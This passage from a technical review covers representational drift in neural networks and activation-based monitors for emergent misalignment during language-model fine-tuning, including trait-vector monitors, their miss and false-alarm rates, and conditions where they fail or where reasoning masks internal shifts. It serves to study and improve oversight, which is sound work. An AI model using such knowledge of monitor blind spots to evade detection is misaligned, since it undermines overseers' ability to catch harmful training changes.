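They then trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, with a separate output layer for each task. They repeated this with four seeds and fitted a crosscoder to each run. As accuracy fell, the five most important features of each task changed little in how much they overlapped with other features. The vectors of these important features tended to shrink as the network learned later tasks, which suggested fading.

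To check whether misreading caused the lost accuracy, Masip and colleagues built new output layers from the features' current vectors, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely improved it on the others, so they concluded that fading mattered more than misreading. The test is weaker than refitting a readout with labels, because it relies on the crosscoder having found the right features. In the ResNet and DenseNet experiments described earlier, refitting recovered most of the lost accuracy. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary and have not tested how much they would change with a different crosscoder for the same network.

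### Persona directions during pretraining

A concept direction avoids the matching problem, because researchers use contrasting texts to define it in the same way at every checkpoint. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) followed directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Other researchers use similar directions to monitor fine-tuning.

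At each checkpoint, they prompted the model to continue text about a character with the trait and a character with the opposite trait. A second language model scored the continuations, and they kept the ones that were coherent and clearly showed the intended character. They computed the trait's direction from the two sets, then used it to steer the model and measured how much more strongly the trait appeared in new text.

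Moskvoretskii and colleagues found directions that could steer the model within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have formed earlier, but the method cannot work until the model writes coherent text. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas steering towards humour still had only a weak effect at the end of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints also steered the finished model, which by then had been trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The researchers ran controls with random and shuffled directions and found broadly similar results in a second model, Apertus-8B.

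The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. This is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but most of each early direction is still unexplained. If both directions have length 1, the early one is the sum of about 0.3 times the final one and a perpendicular part of length about 0.95. Steering with each part separately would show whether the early direction steers the finished model only because it contains some of the final one, or whether the perpendicular part also has an effect.

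The low similarity may also overstate how far the directions moved. Each direction came from at most 100 continuations per side, and fewer passed the filter when the model wrote poorly, so sampling error was probably largest at the early checkpoints. The model also wrote new continuations at each checkpoint, so the inputs changed along with the weights. A fixed set of reference inputs would have prevented this.

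## When representations move and behaviour does not

A stored concept direction or readout can stop working even though the network still produces exactly the same outputs. A network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them is the simplest one that shows why.

### Many hidden layers, one output

The first layer turns an input *x* into the activation *h* = *W*₁*x*, and the second turns *h* into the output *y* = *W*₂*h* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Now choose any invertible matrix *A*, replace *W*₁ with *AW*₁, and replace *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹. The activation changes from *h* to *Ah*, but the output is

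*W*₂*A*⁻¹*AW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x* = *y*,

because *A*⁻¹*A* is the identity matrix.

Suppose an input has the activation (3, 1), and the second layer subtracts the second unit from the first, so the output is 2. If *A* sends (*a*, *b*) to (2*a* + *b*, *b*), the new activation is (7, 1). The new second-layer weights *W*₂*A*⁻¹ are (0.5, −1.5), so the output is still 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. But a monitor that still subtracts the second unit from the first would read 6. Harmless fine-tuning could shift the reading of a stored trait direction in the same way.

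No information is lost, because replacing a readout's weights *r* with *rA*⁻¹ restores its old readings. Refitting the readout would find these weights, given enough data.

Nonlinear networks have fewer exact symmetries of this kind. If a layer uses ReLU, a general matrix *A* changes the result. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones still leaves the result unchanged, as does swapping two units along with their weights.

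### Which solutions remove the freedom

*Not all solutions are created equal*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, works out all the weights that solve a task equally well in a two-layer linear network. There are more of these solutions than *A* alone provides, because the hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that don't matter for the task, as long as *W*₂ cancels them.

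The broadest group of solutions contains every pair of weight matrices with the lowest possible training error. A narrower group contains only those pairs whose combined map *W*₂*W*₁ is also as small as possible. Both groups allow almost any arrangement of the hidden activations. In one example, a network learns to place 16 items in a hierarchy of categories, and its weights are chosen so that the hidden activations form a picture of an elephant while the answers stay the same.

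Two other groups remove most of this freedom. One minimises the total squared size of the hidden activations and the second-layer weights. The other minimises the total squared size of all the weights, which is the quantity that weight decay penalises. Within either group, the activations of the training inputs can differ only by a rotation or reflection *R*. If the columns of *H* are these activations, the table of dot products between them is

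(*RH*)ᵀ*RH* = *H*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*RH* = *H*ᵀ*H*,

so it is the same for every solution in the group.

The smallest case has one input, two hidden units and one output, and must multiply the input by 4. If the weights can be any size, the first-layer weights could be (4, 0) with second-layer weights (1, 0), or (1, 3) with (1, 1). The solutions with the smallest weights use the same vector of length 2 in both layers, and it can point in any direction. If it turns from (2, 0) to (0, 2), a readout of the first unit falls from 2 to 0 for an input of 1. Using the smallest weights therefore fixes the distances between activations, but an old readout can still fail, as with the rotated clusters earlier.

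The study produced the drift described earlier, which ruined old readouts, by taking random walks through these groups in networks with 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs. For the broadest group, each step added a little noise to both weight matrices and then used gradient descent to return to a solution. The distances between activations kept changing in walks among solutions without the stricter size limits, but stayed fixed when those limits applied. A change in the distance between two centroids is therefore better evidence of a change in function if something keeps the weights or activations small.

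Noise in the weights can narrow the choice of hidden activations. If the weights of the two layers have random errors *E*₁ and *E*₂, the output becomes (*W*₂ + *E*₂)(*W*₁ + *E*₁)*x*. Its expansion includes the error terms *W*₂*E*₁*x* and *E*₂*W*₁*x*, which grow with the second-layer weights and the hidden activations *W*₁*x*. The solutions most robust to this noise keep both small. Noise in the inputs doesn't narrow the choice, because its effect on the output depends only on the combined map *W*₂*W*₁. Good performance on new data doesn't narrow it either.

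The study also altered a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. The changes made the activations of 1,024 training images form a picture of two elephants, but the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In a separate test, the study added units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These units can't affect the output, but they do affect the distances between activations. These examples show that such changes are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. Before the ReLU network was altered, training from small initial weights had given it activations that reflected the task.

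### How ordinary training causes drift

Stochastic gradient descent computes each weight update from a few examples, so its steps are noisy even after the loss has levelled off. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) worked out the effect of this noise in a linear network trained with weight decay, one example at a time, to reproduce its input.

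In the earlier example, the solutions form a circle. When noise pushes the weights off the circle, the loss rises and training pulls them back. Noise that pushes them around the circle doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't correct it. Movements off the circle therefore stay small, while movements around it add up to a random walk. After 10,000 independent steps of equal size, the weights are typically 100 steps from where they started, and the hidden activations have rotated accordingly.

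In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, the gradient has no component along the set of solutions when the weights are exactly on it. When noise pushes the weights off the set, the gradient has a component along it proportional to their distance from it. With a learning rate η, the square of that distance is typically proportional to η. Each step along the set is η times something proportional to the distance, so the squared step is proportional to η² × η = η³. Halving the learning rate therefore makes the drift, measured as squared distance per step, eight times slower.

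They also found that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly, which matches recordings from the piriform cortex, a brain area that processes smells. If this carries over to larger networks, a cluster for a rare class may move more than one for a common class, even if training hasn't targeted either.

Parts of the input that the task ignores can supply the noise. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, explains this with a one-layer network that learns to keep the directions in which its inputs vary most and discard the rest. It computes *y* = *Wx* and updates its weights by Oja's rule,

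Δ*W* = η*y*(*x* − *W*ᵀ*y*)ᵀ.

An input *x* is the sum of a part *x*∥ that the trained network keeps and a part *x*⊥ that it discards. At a solution, *Wx*⊥ is zero, so *y* = *Wx*∥. The term *W*ᵀ*y* reconstructs the part the network keeps, which leaves *x* − *W*ᵀ*y* = *x*⊥. The update is therefore

Δ*W* = η*Wx*∥*x*⊥ᵀ.

The weights change only when both parts of the input are present. The discarded part then disturbs the weights that represent the other part. These disturbances push the weights off the set of solutions, and the hidden activations drift as before.

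For this network, when the discarded parts have a small variance λ, the rate of drift is proportional to λ² times the number of discarded dimensions. Pashakhanloo found that simulations closely matched such predictions.

A supervised two-layer network also drifts when the irrelevant variance is zero. If the inputs have *n* dimensions, of which *k* matter for the task, and the weight decay is γ, the rate in the simplest case is about

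(η³γ⁴/16)(*k* − 1)[*k* + 2 + (*n* − *k*)λ/2].

With *k* = 10, *n* = 110 and λ = 0.1, the term in square brackets is 17, compared with 12 when λ is zero, so the irrelevant inputs speed up the drift by about 42%. Weight decay limits the drift to rotations, but in this model doubling it makes those rotations 16 times faster. Because of the factor *k* − 1, a task with only one relevant dimension, such as multiplying a number by 4, has no drift of this kind.

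These formulas assume a small learning rate and a network that has already learned its task, so they don't describe drift during fine-tuning on new material. Van der Veldt and colleagues suggest that learning a new task could make the representation of an old one drift, if some process maintains performance on the old task. The evidence from animals is mixed. They cite an experiment by Elyasaf and colleagues in which exposing mice to new environments slowed drift in the representation of a familiar one.

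### Drift while a network learns new tasks

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, since researchers can choose how a network protects old knowledge. Van der Veldt and colleagues argued that drift is compatible only with methods that don't explicitly prevent weight changes. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) tested this idea on image classifiers and a recurrent network, which processes input step by step and carries its hidden state forward.

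The image classifier was a ResNet-18, which learned 100 ImageNet classes in 20 tasks of five. After each task, Si and Qin ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network. They avoided batch normalisation, whose stored averages depend on recent training images and could have moved the activations by themselves. They trained ten networks with each of four learning rules:

- Plain sequential training learned each new task but quickly forgot the old ones.
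- Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, almost froze the activations, but the network learned later tasks poorly.
- Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes to old outputs, forgot less than plain training and allowed a moderate amount of drift.
- Replay, which mixed in 300 stored images per old class, gave the best overall retention while the old activations kept drifting.

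With replay, much of the arrangement of the images survived. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, while the correlations between each image's old and new activations had fallen substantially. In the first stage, CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints, although individual activations changed more slowly in early stages than in late ones. One possible explanation is that all images share a strong activation pattern in the first stage. That pattern would keep each image's correlation with its earlier activation high, but CKA would subtract it.

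The recurrent network had 256 hidden units and learned 18 cognitive tasks, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus or comparing two stimuli. With replay, accuracy was at least 0.95 for nearly every combination of task and checkpoint. The exceptions were brief. For example, accuracy on tasks that required a response towards a stimulus fell just after the network began to learn the opposite response.

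Si and Qin then compared the activity of all units over whole trials of one task. The correlation with the first checkpoint had fallen to 0.59 by the last, 17 tasks later. It was 0.63 for each unit's average activity over a trial, but about 0.43 for the time course of individual units. The timing of the units' activity had therefore changed more than its average level. These correlations compare activity unit by unit, so a rotation of the hidden layer would also lower them.

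The results support the claim that the learning rule affects drift, but they aren't a fair ranking of the rules. Elastic weight consolidation used a very strong penalty, and a weaker one might have allowed both more drift and more learning. Si and Qin acknowledge that they didn't match the methods for retention, new learning or total movement of the weights. They also always gave the image classifier the task label for each image, and never varied the order of the tasks. In the recurrent network, only replay retained old tasks well enough for a useful comparison with plain training. Training another network for the same length of time on the first task alone would help separate drift caused by new tasks from drift caused by gradient noise.

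### Holding an old representation still

Even if drift is harmless, someone might want to prevent it so that stored readouts keep working. To find out what the drawbacks would be, Si and Qin added a drift penalty to replay in the image classifier. They saved the third- and fourth-stage activations for a fixed set of first-task images. During later training, they penalised the squared distance between the current and saved activations, divided by the average squared length of the saved ones.

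A stronger penalty reduced drift without harming accuracy on the first task, but it also reduced accuracy on new tasks, measured as the best validation accuracy reached during training on each one. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off between reducing drift and learning new tasks than the comparison of learning rules, because only the penalty strength changed.

This result doesn't show that drift helps learning. As Si and Qin point out, the penalty may restrict the network in ways unrelated to drift. Drift could also be an unavoidable by-product of the weight changes that new tasks require, which is closer to the view of van der Veldt and colleagues. Another kind of penalty might prevent drift while impairing learning less.

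Si and Qin's penalty counts a rotation of the whole layer as drift, even if later layers can compensate. One candidate to replace it is a penalty on changes in the distances between activations, which would leave the network free to rotate the layer. Stored readouts would then need a correction for the rotation, but they could keep working without every activation staying in place. CAMP, which penalises only unpredictable movement, gives some reason for optimism because it combined more drift with higher accuracy.

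### When behaviour changes and the measured layer does not

Behaviour can also change when the activations of a measured layer do not. In the two-layer network, replacing *W*₂ with −*W*₂ reverses the sign of every output but leaves every hidden activation unchanged. Displacement is zero, CKA is 1 and an old readout is as accurate as before. In a deeper network, the same thing happens if training changes only the layers after the measured one. Measuring a later layer as well would help, as would comparing the two checkpoints' weights to see which layers changed.

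A change that affects few inputs can disappear in an average. Suppose a model learns to respond differently to a phrase that appears in 10 of 10,000 reference inputs. If the activations of those 10 inputs each move by 20 in the same direction and the others stay still, the centroid moves by only 20 × 10/10,000 = 0.02. Listing the inputs that moved furthest would reveal the change.

In very wide networks, tiny movements of the activations can change behaviour on every input. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe a theoretical limit, the "lazy" regime, in which the similarities between activations stay the same throughout learning while the network's outputs change. This is possible because many small changes can add up. Suppose a layer has a million units, each with an activation of about 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.001 or −0.001. If every activation changes by 0.001 in the direction that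 raises the output, the output rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1. But the activation vector, which has a length of about 1,000, moves a distance of only 1, or 0.1% of its length. Measuring the outputs directly would reveal the change, but dividing displacement by the cluster's spread might not, because the spread doesn't depend on how strongly the output responds to each direction.

### What each kind of similarity implies

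Almudévar and Ortega formally define two kinds of similarity between representations and analyze when one implies the other. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input as a whole. When the correct answer depends only on the input, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The reverse does not follow, because two networks can keep the same information about the answer and discard different details of the input.

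The guarantee also holds for limited readouts, such as linear ones, under two further conditions. There must be allowed maps that convert each representation into the other without loss, and applying two allowed maps in a row must give another allowed map. Linear maps meet the second condition because the product of two matrices is a matrix. In the two-layer network, *h* and *Ah* are therefore equivalent for anyone who can refit a linear readout.

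This is consistent with the finding in *Not all solutions are created equal* that networks with the same representation can have different functions, because the two papers define function differently. For Almudévar and Ortega, it is the information that an ideal readout could extract, not the output of the network's actual later layers. After *W*₂ changes sign, the hidden layer is still functionally similar in their sense to what it was before, although every nonzero output is different. To conclude that the outputs are the same, one also has to know that the later layers haven't changed and, in a language model, that the activations of every token those layers use are the same.

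The guarantee requires perfect similarity, not just a high score. Almudévar and Ortega score similarity as the share of variance in one representation that can be predicted from the other, using the lower value of the two directions. In the earlier example with a third unit of variance 1,000, clusters A and B could merge completely while this score stayed at about 0.996, because their separation made up only 4 of the total variance of 1,006.

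In their experiments, high similarity scores nevertheless predicted that stitching would preserve accuracy. Stitching feeds one network's activations through a simple trained map into the later layers of another. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, the chance that the stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also kept that much accuracy.

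Stitching often worked better in one direction than the other, because a layer that has discarded information can't supply it to a network that needs it. To compare two checkpoints, researchers would therefore have to connect the new checkpoint's early layers to the old one's later layers, and vice versa. Almudévar and Ortega tested only image models trained with labels, none of them transformers, so it is unclear how high a score would give similar confidence in a language model.

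## Whether drift during fine-tuning predicts changes in a language model's behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a language model's activations, but some of this drift has no effect on its answers. Drift could predict changes in behaviour in three senses. It correlates with behaviour if the checkpoints whose activations moved furthest also tend to behave most differently. This is enough for deciding which checkpoints to test more thoroughly. Drift gives advance warning if it becomes visible at an earlier checkpoint than the change in behaviour, which is required for stopping a training run before any harm appears. Drift causes the change if undoing the drift alone would restore the old behaviour, which is required for repairing a model by reversing the drift.

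### Persona vectors

Several attempts to monitor fine-tuning build on persona vectors, the concept directions for character traits that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can extract such a vector, *v*, from a description of the trait in ordinary language. To follow the trait through fine-tuning, researchers run the same prompts through each checkpoint and calculate how far the mean activation has moved along the vector:

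shift = (*m*′ − *m*) · *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *m* is the mean before fine-tuning and *m*′ is the mean after it. Suppose the vector points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the mean moves by (2, 1), the shift is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If it moves by (−4, 3), it travels more than twice as far, but the shift is zero because the movement is at right angles to the vector.

Steering a model away from the trait along the same vector could also counteract an unwanted effect of fine-tuning.

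In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) independently tested how well this shift tracks behaviour. They rebuilt the persona vector for evil from the published prompts, using 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses, and used the shift along it to predict emergent misalignment at checkpoints of models fine-tuned on unfamiliar datasets. The shift ranked a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint above a randomly chosen safe one 94% of the time. As an alarm, it missed only 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but went off at 25.5% of the safe ones. A different way of converting the shift into a prediction cut the false alarms to 8.4% but raised the misses to 14.7%. One persona vector is therefore highly informative about misalignment, but not enough for a precise alarm.

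### Correlations between separation and behaviour

Elcock and colleagues tested for a correlation using the separation ratio, which differs from movement along a persona vector. If both of a concept's centroids shift equally along the vector, the ratio stays at 1 even though the activations have moved.

They adapted four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to mathematics or programming. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's solutions and rewards correct ones. On average, supervised fine-tuning changed a behavioural score by 5.0 percentage points and reinforcement learning by 1.5. For each concept, the table shows the correlation between the change in separation and the change in behaviour. The last column shows how wide the intervals would be if the data contained only eight independent points.

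| Concept | Correlation | Reported 95% interval | With eight independent points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 | −0.99 to −0.74 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 | −0.96 to −0.17 |
| Stereotyping | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
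| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 | −0.23 to 0.91 |

Elcock and colleagues don't report how many points went into each correlation, but their confidence intervals suggest about 20. They used Fisher's transformation, in which artanh(*r*) has a margin of error of 1.96/√(*n* − 3) for *n* independent points. For power-seeking the margin is about 0.46, so *n* is about 21, and the other concepts give similar values.

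Each point is a checkpoint, and checkpoints from the same training run aren't independent because they share a starting model, a dataset and a random seed. Any two quantities that grow steadily during training will also correlate. Elcock and colleagues trained each combination of model, method and task only once. If their 20 or so points are equivalent to only eight independent ones, one for each combination of model and task, the margin grows to 0.88. Three of the seven intervals then include zero, while those for power-seeking, refusal, self-awareness and sycophancy still exclude it. A safer analysis would use one checkpoint per run, or fit the relationship on three models and test it on the fourth.

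Mixing training methods can also inflate a correlation. Suppose half the points come from reinforcement learning and cluster around (0, 0), and half come from supervised fine-tuning and cluster around (1, 1), with independent scatter of standard deviation 0.3 in each direction. The correlation over all the points is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.74, although the two quantities are unrelated within each method. Computing the correlation separately for each method would show whether this happened here.

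The ratio is harder to use as a warning because its correlation with behaviour changes sign between concepts. When centroids moved closer together, behavioural scores tended to be lower for five concepts but higher for sycophancy and power-seeking. Elcock and colleagues suggest that some directions may encode the absence of a behaviour, or that some scores run the opposite way. In either case, someone monitoring a new concept would have to learn from earlier training runs whether a falling ratio indicates better or worse behaviour.

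Total distance from the original model is even less informative, since it kept growing whether behaviour partly recovered, as sycophancy did, or got worse. In one model trained on mathematics, the instruction-following score was 7.4 points below its starting value at the first checkpoint and 11.8 points below at the last. The study is good evidence that separation and behaviour change together, at least for some concepts, but it doesn't test whether changes in separation predict later changes in behaviour.

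### A monitor built on seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues set a harder test, which was to predict behaviour in training runs that had played no part in building the monitor. They used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. The monitor works as follows:

1. For each trait, write five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, and pair each with 30 questions. The two sets of activations give the trait's direction, scaled to length 1.
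2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculate how far their mean activation has moved along each of the seven directions.
3. Divide the seven shifts by the length of the original model's mean activation, because these lengths differ about 80-fold between models.
4. Use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to convert the seven shifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.

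To train the forests, they fine-tuned each model on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The test runs used three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. Using three seeds for each combination gave 36 test runs, with 13 checkpoints each, for a total of 468 test checkpoints.

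GPT-4o graded each checkpoint's answers to 72 questions unrelated to the training data. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned. When all 72 answers are usable, a fifth misaligned answer changes the label from safe to dangerous. If the true rate is 6%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points from chance alone. The grading seems reliable, since a second judge from another company agreed with GPT-4o's label for the final checkpoint of every run.

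The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, or 1.8%, and raised 5 false alarms at the 251 safe ones, or 2.0%. The 95% intervals run from 0.4% to 3.6% and from 0.4% to 4.4%. Nghiem and colleagues calculated them by resampling whole runs, which allows for the dependence between checkpoints. They also tried several simpler or less specific inputs:

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
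|---|---|---|
| Seven trait shifts, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait shifts, gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven trait shifts, linear model | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of earlier drift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Distance moved, ignoring direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

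A monitor that uses only distance finds about three quarters of the dangerous checkpoints, with no more false alarms than the full monitor. Detecting most of the rest depends on the choice of directions. Random forests using seven directions for neutral concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and those using seven random directions missed 43.9%.

The advantage also depends on using a random forest. With a linear model, the seven main directions of earlier drift did better overall than the seven traits. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, ranked checkpoints better than random forests did on the calibration data, but choosing it for that reason would have led to nearly six times as many false alarms.

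The monitor detects a general pattern of harmful fine-tuning more than it diagnoses a particular fault, so the trait names are only a loose guide to what has gone wrong. When Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, honesty alone still missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. The traits that mattered most differed between models. About 79% of the variation in drift across the calibration runs lay along one direction, which combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking.

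The test datasets were also fairly similar to the calibration data. Fine-tuning on number sequences never made a model dangerous, so all 24 dangerous runs used financial advice or misinformation, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left medical advice out of the calibration data and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in LLaMA and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

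The failures in Qwen and Gemma were inevitable because a random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a rate above the highest one there. Without the medical runs, these two models had no calibration checkpoints above 6%. In another test, the forests' training data included no advice, but it did include stories that encouraged recklessness in extreme sports. These forests missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, compared with 68.0% without the sports data. The monitor can therefore recognise harm from a new topic, as long as its calibration data includes some harmful runs for the same model.

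### False alarms when dangerous checkpoints are rare

Almost half of the test checkpoints were dangerous, which would be unusual in practice. If a share *p* of checkpoints is dangerous, the monitor detects a share *s* of those, and it raises false alarms at a share *f* of the safe ones, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

In the test, 213 of the 218 alarms (98%) were correct. If 100 of 10,000 checkpoints were dangerous, the monitor would detect about 98 of them but also raise about 198 false alarms at the 9,900 safe checkpoints. Only about one in three alarms (98 of 296) would then be correct, compared with one in 13 for gradient boosting and one in 27 for the persona vector for evil.

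An alarm that is right a third of the time can still be useful for choosing which checkpoints to test. Running the full behavioural test at only the 296 flagged checkpoints, instead of all 10,000, would cover 98 of the 100 dangerous ones. Stopping a training run automatically at every alarm would be much harder to justify.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are equally likely at every safe checkpoint, but in the test they weren't. All five occurred in runs that later became dangerous. Those runs had 95 safe checkpoints in total, so their false alarm rate was about 5%. The 12 harmless runs had no false alarms in 156 checkpoints. If those checkpoints were independent, the true rate would be below about 1.9% with 95% confidence. But with only 12 runs, the share of harmless runs that set off an alarm could still be as high as 22%. These runs were also an easy test, because all 12 used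 number sequences, which barely moved the activations. For a company whose fine-tuning runs are nearly all harmless, the estimate that one alarm in three is correct could therefore be too low or too high.

### Whether the alarm comes early

The five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings. To check this, Nghiem and colleagues compared the first alarm in each of the 24 dangerous runs with the first checkpoint at which the measured misalignment rate passed 6%. The alarm came earlier in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero.

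The monitor appeared to give advance warning in some settings. On risky financial advice, its signal came an average of 10 steps before the behavioural crossing for LLaMA and 3.3 steps before it for Qwen. But checkpoints were 10 steps apart, and one extra misaligned answer out of 72 can move the behavioural crossing by that much. More frequent checkpoints and a larger behavioural test would show whether those leads are real. Nghiem and colleagues describe the monitor as a way to screen checkpoints that takes little computation, and they don't claim consistent advance warning.

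### When the monitor needs recalibrating

The monitor's accuracy often fell when the conditions differed from those in which it was calibrated. These are the results with random forests:

| Conditions | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| As in the main test | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded trait instructions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| All weights fine-tuned instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
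| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), no recalibration | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), no recalibration | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), recalibrated | 16.4% | 0% |

In several of these cases, the shifts still ranked checkpoints well, and the threshold was the main problem. When all the weights were trained, a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint still scored above a safe one 93% of the time, but the predicted rates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses from 21.7% to 8.9%, though finding that threshold required behavioural labels from the new runs. Drift also levelled off sooner, within 10 steps compared with about 60 under LoRA.

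Long training runs caused false alarms. In 626-step runs on harmless instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the main drift direction went off at about 69% of checkpoints. Including the step number as an input and adding a long harmless run to the calibration data reduced the false alarm rate to at most 2.8% for any model. The revised alarm also detected every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

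Recalibrating the monitor did not make it reliable when the starting model was already misaligned. The original version never raised an alarm, and the recalibrated one had no threshold that kept both misses and false alarms low. The monitor measures change from the starting model, so it needs one whose behaviour someone has already checked.

### Matched benign fine-tunes

Nghiem and colleagues built a matched control from the extreme-sports data by having GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to every prompt that had a reckless one. They fine-tuned each model separately on the two versions, with the same settings and three seeds for each. Fine-tuning on the reckless answers raised the final misalignment rate to between 7.4% and 26.4%, while fine-tuning on the safe ones left it below 0.5%.

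The safe answers still caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in LLaMA and 65% as much in Qwen, but only about a third as much in Mistral and Gemma. An alarm based on distance could easily confuse the two in LLaMA. The full monitor distinguished them much better because the relative sizes of the seven shifts differed between them. It missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms at 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

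Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained models on the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers in small steps from none to all. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan measured the trait shifts with Nghiem and colleagues' published code and expressed each as a percentage of the difference between a model trained only on harmful answers and one trained only on correct ones.

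In Qwen, training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about two thirds as far from the original model's as training on wholly harmful advice did, much as in Nghiem and colleagues' control. Yet the model trained on correct advice became no less aligned on Kaplan's closest behavioural measure, which tests whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. Without the matched control, this reading would look like a large move towards power-seeking.

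Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift in power-seeking and by about 20% in corrigibility and confidence. Drawing new samples of the prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so an error bar based only on the choice of prompts is much too narrow. At 25% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had moved 20% of its full shift, barely more than the difference between two seeds.

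Subtracting a benign control can also hide harm. Kaplan's models trained on correct advice refused fewer harmful requests than the originals, by 19 percentage points in Llama and 31 in Qwen with its reasoning switched off. Kaplan did not plan these comparisons in advance, but earlier studies had also found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Kaplan cites Springer and colleagues (2026), who give a geometric explanation of the effect. Subtracting the control isolates the effect of the harmful answers, but deciding whether to release the model also requires comparing its behaviour with the original's.

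### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan found that a large internal shift can coincide with almost no change in a model's answers. The behavioural test had 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, and every model took the test twice. A model's two sets of answers differed by 0.6 points on average over 40 comparisons, so repeating the test on an unchanged model gave roughly the same result. The table shows Qwen's results relative to the model trained only on correct advice.

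| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking reading, share of full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| The same change as a share of the full change | 11% | 35% | 71% | 84% | 100% |
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |

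With reasoning off, behaviour followed the internal reading closely. The reading was slightly ahead at 25%, 50% and 90% harmful data, but the gap was no larger than the difference two seeds could produce. With reasoning on, the share of aligned answers was 1.2 points lower for the model trained on 75% harmful data, which is indistinguishable from no change. Kaplan estimates that any real difference was within about 3 points. The same contrast appeared on the held-out medical questions, where the model trained on 75% harmful data gave harmful answers to 42% of questions with reasoning off and 2% with it on.

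Kaplan took the reading from the prompt with reasoning switched off, so it can't distinguish the two cases. It measures what the model learned, before any reasoning can affect the answer. A second reading after the reasoning, just before the answer begins, might show whether the reasoning moves the activations back.

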